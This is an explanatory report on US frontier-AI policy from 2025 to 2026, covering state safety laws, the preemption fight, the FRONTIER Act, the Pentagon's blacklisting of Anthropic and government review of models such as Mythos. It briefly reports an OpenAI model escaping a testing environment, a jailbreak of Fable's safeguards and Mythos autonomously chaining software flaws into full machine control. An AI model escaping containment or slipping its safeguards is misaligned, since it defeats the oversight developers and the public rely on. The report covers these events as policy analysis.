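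SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and annually review a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

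Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must include their risk assessments in these reports and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the law sets up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers.

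The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for breaking its own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Other late concessions, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic supported the bill.

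The table sets the law against the bill that Newsom had vetoed.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations, with no cost test |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Published before training begins | Published and reviewed every year |
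| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Internal use | Mostly banned for such a model | Confidential risk summaries go to the state |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost in the most serious cases, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
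| Board of Frontier Models | Created | Dropped |

The largest concession was dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 only requires a developer to publish a framework for deciding whether to release a model, and then to follow it. A company can comply with a weak framework, although critics, journalists and rivals can read it. Advocates also accepted much smaller penalties. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the penalty for a serious first violation of SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

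Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small specialised models applies equally to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. He signed SB 53 anyway, which suggests that the duties and penalties in SB 1047 bothered him more than which models it covered.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whose run for Congress later drew heavy super PAC spending. Their version barred the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

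Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and drops the release ban. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is still stricter than California's in two respects: developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

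Illinois followed in 2026 with its own frontier law, SB 315. All three states are Democratic strongholds, but the idea was spreading to Republican ones. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same two thresholds that would also require published child protection plans for popular chatbots.

### Preemption without Congress

Trump backed preemption in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Supporters in Congress tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. This attempt failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

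On 11 December Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge them in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of the $42.5 billion federal broadband programme not needed to build networks. The order called on Congress to pass a national law but named subjects that should stay with the states, including child safety, data centre infrastructure and governments' own purchases of AI.

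Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state regulation. He is right about presidential power, but the order could still work by making state laws expensive to defend or too risky to pass, and it may have done so in two states.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement, based mainly on giving people notice, on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the original act amid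 complaints from businesses, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change.

Utah is the clearer case. On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI did not end Fiefia's career, but one primary proves little about what voters think of AI.

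The administration sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March. It would set a "minimally burdensome national standard", preempt state laws on developers' liability, and create no new regulatory agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Technology companies praised it. Democrats had little reason to vote for it, since it would require more concessions from the states than from developers.

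The Federal Trade Commission tried another route in July, voting 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's original act as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC disputes the agency's power to do this as well.

None of these measures had produced a decisive judgment by the end of November 2026. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the Justice Department or the trade commission's theory would win a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute. California's law remained in force, and New York's was due to take effect a month later.

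### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte had concluded from the moratorium's defeat that preemption and federal rules must come "in the same piece of legislation". On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits every six months.

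The offer did not satisfy the main opponents of preemption. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called tying the states' hands "a generational mistake." A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

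The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills. Joined by two more members from each party, they introduced the frontier safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had broken out of a testing environment, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape in support of the bill.

The act's duties rise with the size of the developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

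| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an annual compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
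| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The outside bodies, called independent verification organizations, could see a developer's unredacted records at any time and would judge whether its precautions reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This is a loose test, since a company can predict very large benefits for almost any frontier model.

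If one of these bodies found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order at a hearing and in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

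Most other violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million per day. A month-long breach could cost about $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The bill also restores outside audits, which California's advocates had given up. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest and most comprehensive federal proposal so far, which was correct judging by its text.

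The preemption clause is narrower than the June freeze. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, and their protections for minors. But the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Trahan's summary mentions no expiry date, so states could permanently lose the power to regulate frontier safety reporting.

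Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Then the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, and Trahan no longer had to accept the July terms. On 19 November her office published an outline that replaced the clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released a full text.

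### One national rule or many

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues for preemption on economic grounds. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much faster companies would adopt AI if states stopped regulating it.

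The count of bills also overstates how many conflicting state rules frontier AI developers face. Steven Adler, whose analysis Zvi quotes, examined a similar total of more than 1,000 bills and found that about 40 per cent were not really about AI. About 90 per cent of the rest placed no specific requirements on AI developers. Adler estimated that at most 40 or so bills a year matter for frontier development and that about four in five state bills fail, which would leave around eight new laws a year. Zvi concedes that one badly written law in California could still do a lot of damage.

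The existing rules for frontier developers are very similar. New York amended its law to match California's, and Fiefia borrowed the same thresholds for Utah. A company that meets the strictest version of each duty will satisfy all of the rules, and only companies with more than $500 million in revenue face the full set. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger in other areas. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may keep to do it. Small companies might withdraw from states with rules like these.

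The argument from interstate effects is stronger. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said in Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training applies in practice to people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislators. A catastrophe caused by that model would also cross state lines. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government. Catastrophic risk, the AI safety movement's own subject, is therefore the part of AI policy with the best claim to a national rule.

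But the federal government has no such rule. When the moratorium's supporters warned of a patchwork of state laws in 2025, Blackburn answered that Congress had failed to pass laws on AI's main harms and the states had acted instead. That was still true of frontier safety in December 2026. Preempting SB 53 without a replacement would leave the largest developers with no general legal duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident. This argument works against the moratorium and most of the executive order, but it is weak against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state laws with tougher federal rules.

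Opponents of the July bill therefore had to argue instead that Congress is slow to revise its laws and AI changes quickly. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". If states may not add to a federal law, any gap in it stays open until Congress acts again. Floor preemption addresses this by letting states add stricter rules, but it denies companies the single standard they want. Someone, probably a judge, would also have to decide whether a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but lower penalties is more protective than the federal one.

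## The administration's conflict with Anthropic

Anthropic, the large AI company most closely identified with AI safety, had supported SB 53. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed the law, David Sacks accused the company on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). By the following summer, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and the Commerce Department had forced it to switch off its two most advanced models, though other officials kept seeking its help.

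Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025). Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". This overstates its role, since few of the state AI bills of 2025 placed any duty on frontier developers. He later called Anthropic "left-wing" and said it employed Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda" (Pigman, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, 2026).

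Anthropic replied by stressing how much it agreed with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the White House in many areas, according to The Decoder. A week later Dario Amodei rejected Sacks's claims and aligned himself with JD Vance's views on AI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. At that point the dispute was mostly verbal, and Anthropic still had its government contracts.

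### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The relationship was good, judging by the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

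Anthropic let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) points out. But its terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how they used Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence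 secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

The dispute worsened after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that month. An Anthropic executive had raised questions with a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the Maduro raid. Defence officials took this as a sign that the company might interfere in a mission. Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to how they had used Claude.

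On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On the 26th Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

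More than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then issued the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### What a supply-chain risk designation does

The designation lets officials exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or tamper with. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers before Hegseth invoked them against Anthropic. He relied on two statutes, section 3252 of the military procurement code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and the differences between them decided much of the litigation.

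| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might tamper with the product | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as tampering | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| What the supplier can lose | Work on the Pentagon's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Result in court | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

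Neither statute allowed the general boycott that Hegseth had announced, and the formal measures were narrower. After Hegseth signed his determination on 3 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Trump's instruction reached much further in the first few weeks. The Treasury, the State Department, the health department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

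### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains, only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a FASCSA designation. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military procurement during a war.

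Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government dropped that argument and also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

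The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Michael had tied the loss of trust partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin treated this as direct evidence that officials were punishing speech. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, writing "I think we are very close here". She held that the government had violated the First Amendment, denied Anthropic a fair hearing beforehand and misused section 3252, though the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

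The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates how the product works, and so falls under the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in FASCSA. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under the statute. He thought that if Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

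Katsas rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. He also thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee like the two judges in the majority, dissented. She argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product is not such a threat. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

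Henderson has the better argument about the statute's reach. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition of manipulation would cover all of them, and only the defence secretary's judgment would separate a supplier from a security risk. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind in the statute. The evidence for the majority's worry about reliability was thin, though the worry is reasonable in principle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the judges cited. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly raised in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the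 ordinary commercial version of Claude.

The two decisions are compatible as readings of different statutes. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode, quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The decisions are much harder to reconcile on speech, because both courts were judging why the same officials had acted in the same week.

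Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for defence work, but other agencies can use it, as can contractors in the rest of their business.

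### The June export order

The second clash concerned a risk that the safety movement itself worries about. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mythos is a model with exceptional hacking ability, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

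Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) cited an Axios report that officials had earlier asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which rival models could find without any jailbreak. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish its order or its evidence, so outsiders had little means of checking either account.

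The legal basis for Lutnick's order was also new. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department demand a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, it had said that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export. It had also never used a country-specific rule to require licences for foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

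Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to revisit the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

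The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic alone does not explain the episode. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked "the government picking the customers" (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic turned down a request and then received a formal order. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. Congress had created no such process, and the FRONTIER Act, which would have given developers a hearing and access to the courts, did not appear until the following month.

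### Punishment or a dispute over control

Supporters of the Pentagon see the contract fight as a question of who controls military tools. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a crucial supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses. The sequence of events gives this view some support. Anthropic won clearances and contracts during years of campaigning for AI safety, and it kept them after Sacks's attack. Its dispute with the Pentagon began when it refused a term that Hegseth wanted from every supplier.

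A dispute over control explains why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop as well, or why Hegseth wanted contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. Amodei had offered an orderly departure. Instead, the day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth denounced the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Anthropic had also given $20 million that month to a political group that favours AI safeguards. On this evidence, the dispute started over control and officials then turned it into a punishment, most likely because Anthropic had defied them publicly. Its reputation for safety advocacy probably made it an easier target, but this can't be tested by comparison because no other major supplier publicly refused the same terms.

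The view that the administration was punishing Anthropic also had support well outside the safety movement. The Cato Institute, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the label "plain old bullying".

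The government's conduct makes it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. In April the White House talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model. Two months after the blacklisting, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and adopt Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

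Anthropic seems to have absorbed the financial cost, helped by Lin's early injunction and by the demand for Mythos. By September it was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. Few other suppliers could count on the same protection. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Separately, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly discussing AI's dangers.

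## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order on pre-release testing

Mythos, one of the two models the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026, had already changed the politics of AI safety in Washington that spring. Anthropic announced an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but did not release it to the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. The movement now had an example to give sceptics such as Ted Lieu, who had asked what specific harm a safety law would prevent. Within a month the Trump administration was discussing government review of new models before their release.

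### What Anthropic reported

In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

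Mythos is a general-purpose model, not a special hacking tool, and Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. Every major lab was trying to improve those skills, so other companies were likely to build models with similar hacking ability soon, whether or not they were as careful.

A model that finds flaws helps whoever uses it first, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic planned to hold back general release of models this capable until safeguards could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and to test those safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

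The company had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, so outside evidence matters. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own trials. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement in multi-stage simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks. That weakens the idea that Mythos was unique, but it did little to reassure officials, who now had to consider two companies with such models.

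Banks were an early concern. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about what Mythos could mean for their industry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mentions the meeting in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Banks depend on the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so one unknown flaw can expose many of them at once. The Treasury is the government's main contact with banks on cybersecurity, which helps explain why Bessent became prominent in AI policy that spring.

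Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that by early May the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Claude Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, which the company denied. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products.

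### From mandatory review to a cancelled signing

Officials considered several kinds of review that spring, some of them mandatory. One plan would have required the Pentagon to test any AI model used by federal, state or local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials also briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a broader order, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early draft would have made review mandatory.

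Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, went further and suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A drug maker must show in trials that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it. A similar rule for AI would have shifted the burden of proof to labs, which would have needed permission to release a model even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. Even California's SB 1047 had left developers to judge their own models. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to CSIS, and the order did not include Hassett's idea.

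On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of putting rapid innovation first. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so five leading developers had now promised to let the government test their models for national security risks, though no law required them to.

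The draft order that leaked in May was also voluntary. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with the heads of the main AI companies invited to the Oval Office. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) gives the fullest account of the cancellation. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as AI czar to join a presidential advisory council, telephoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way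 of America's lead. One source explained the cancellation more bluntly, saying the order was "just something doomers wanted".

The objections had some substance. A lab that waits 90 days for a review releases its model later than a rival that skips it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at once with a 90-day review, and about two with a 30-day review. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources for 90-day reviews, but they still thought the drawbacks were worth accepting. They also warned that if the order were abandoned, officials would intervene in AI releases through back channels, with no stable rules.

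Trump's supporters were divided. Bessent reportedly belonged to a group that wanted the order signed. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged the president to make testing mandatory, one of the safety movement's central demands. Many of these populists had also fought the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

### How the order works

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The main change cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30. According to FedScoop (2026), Bessent told Senator Mark Warner the next day that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety" and disputed that the White House had scaled it back. But cutting the review period by two-thirds does seem to scale the order back.

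The testing process has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
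3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen their defences.
5. The developer then decides when to release the model more widely.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does. A company that follows every step could therefore wait well over a month before a public launch. Trump also set no criteria for choosing the partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out, though early access to a frontier model could be worth a lot to a bank or a security firm.

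The order gives no single agency the job of testing the models. It does not mention CAISI, which has the most testing experience, and the agencies in charge only have to consult CAISI's parent agency, NIST. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expected the process to work like a classified intelligence operation because the NSA director decides which models it covers. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking would not meet the threshold, even if it could help someone make a pathogen or deceived its testers. CAISI could still test for those dangers under its separate agreements with the companies.

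The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury and voluntary for companies, to coordinate the scanning of software for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Without coordination, dozens of organisations scanning the same software with powerful models would report many of the same flaws, and the people who maintain the software might not be able to keep up.

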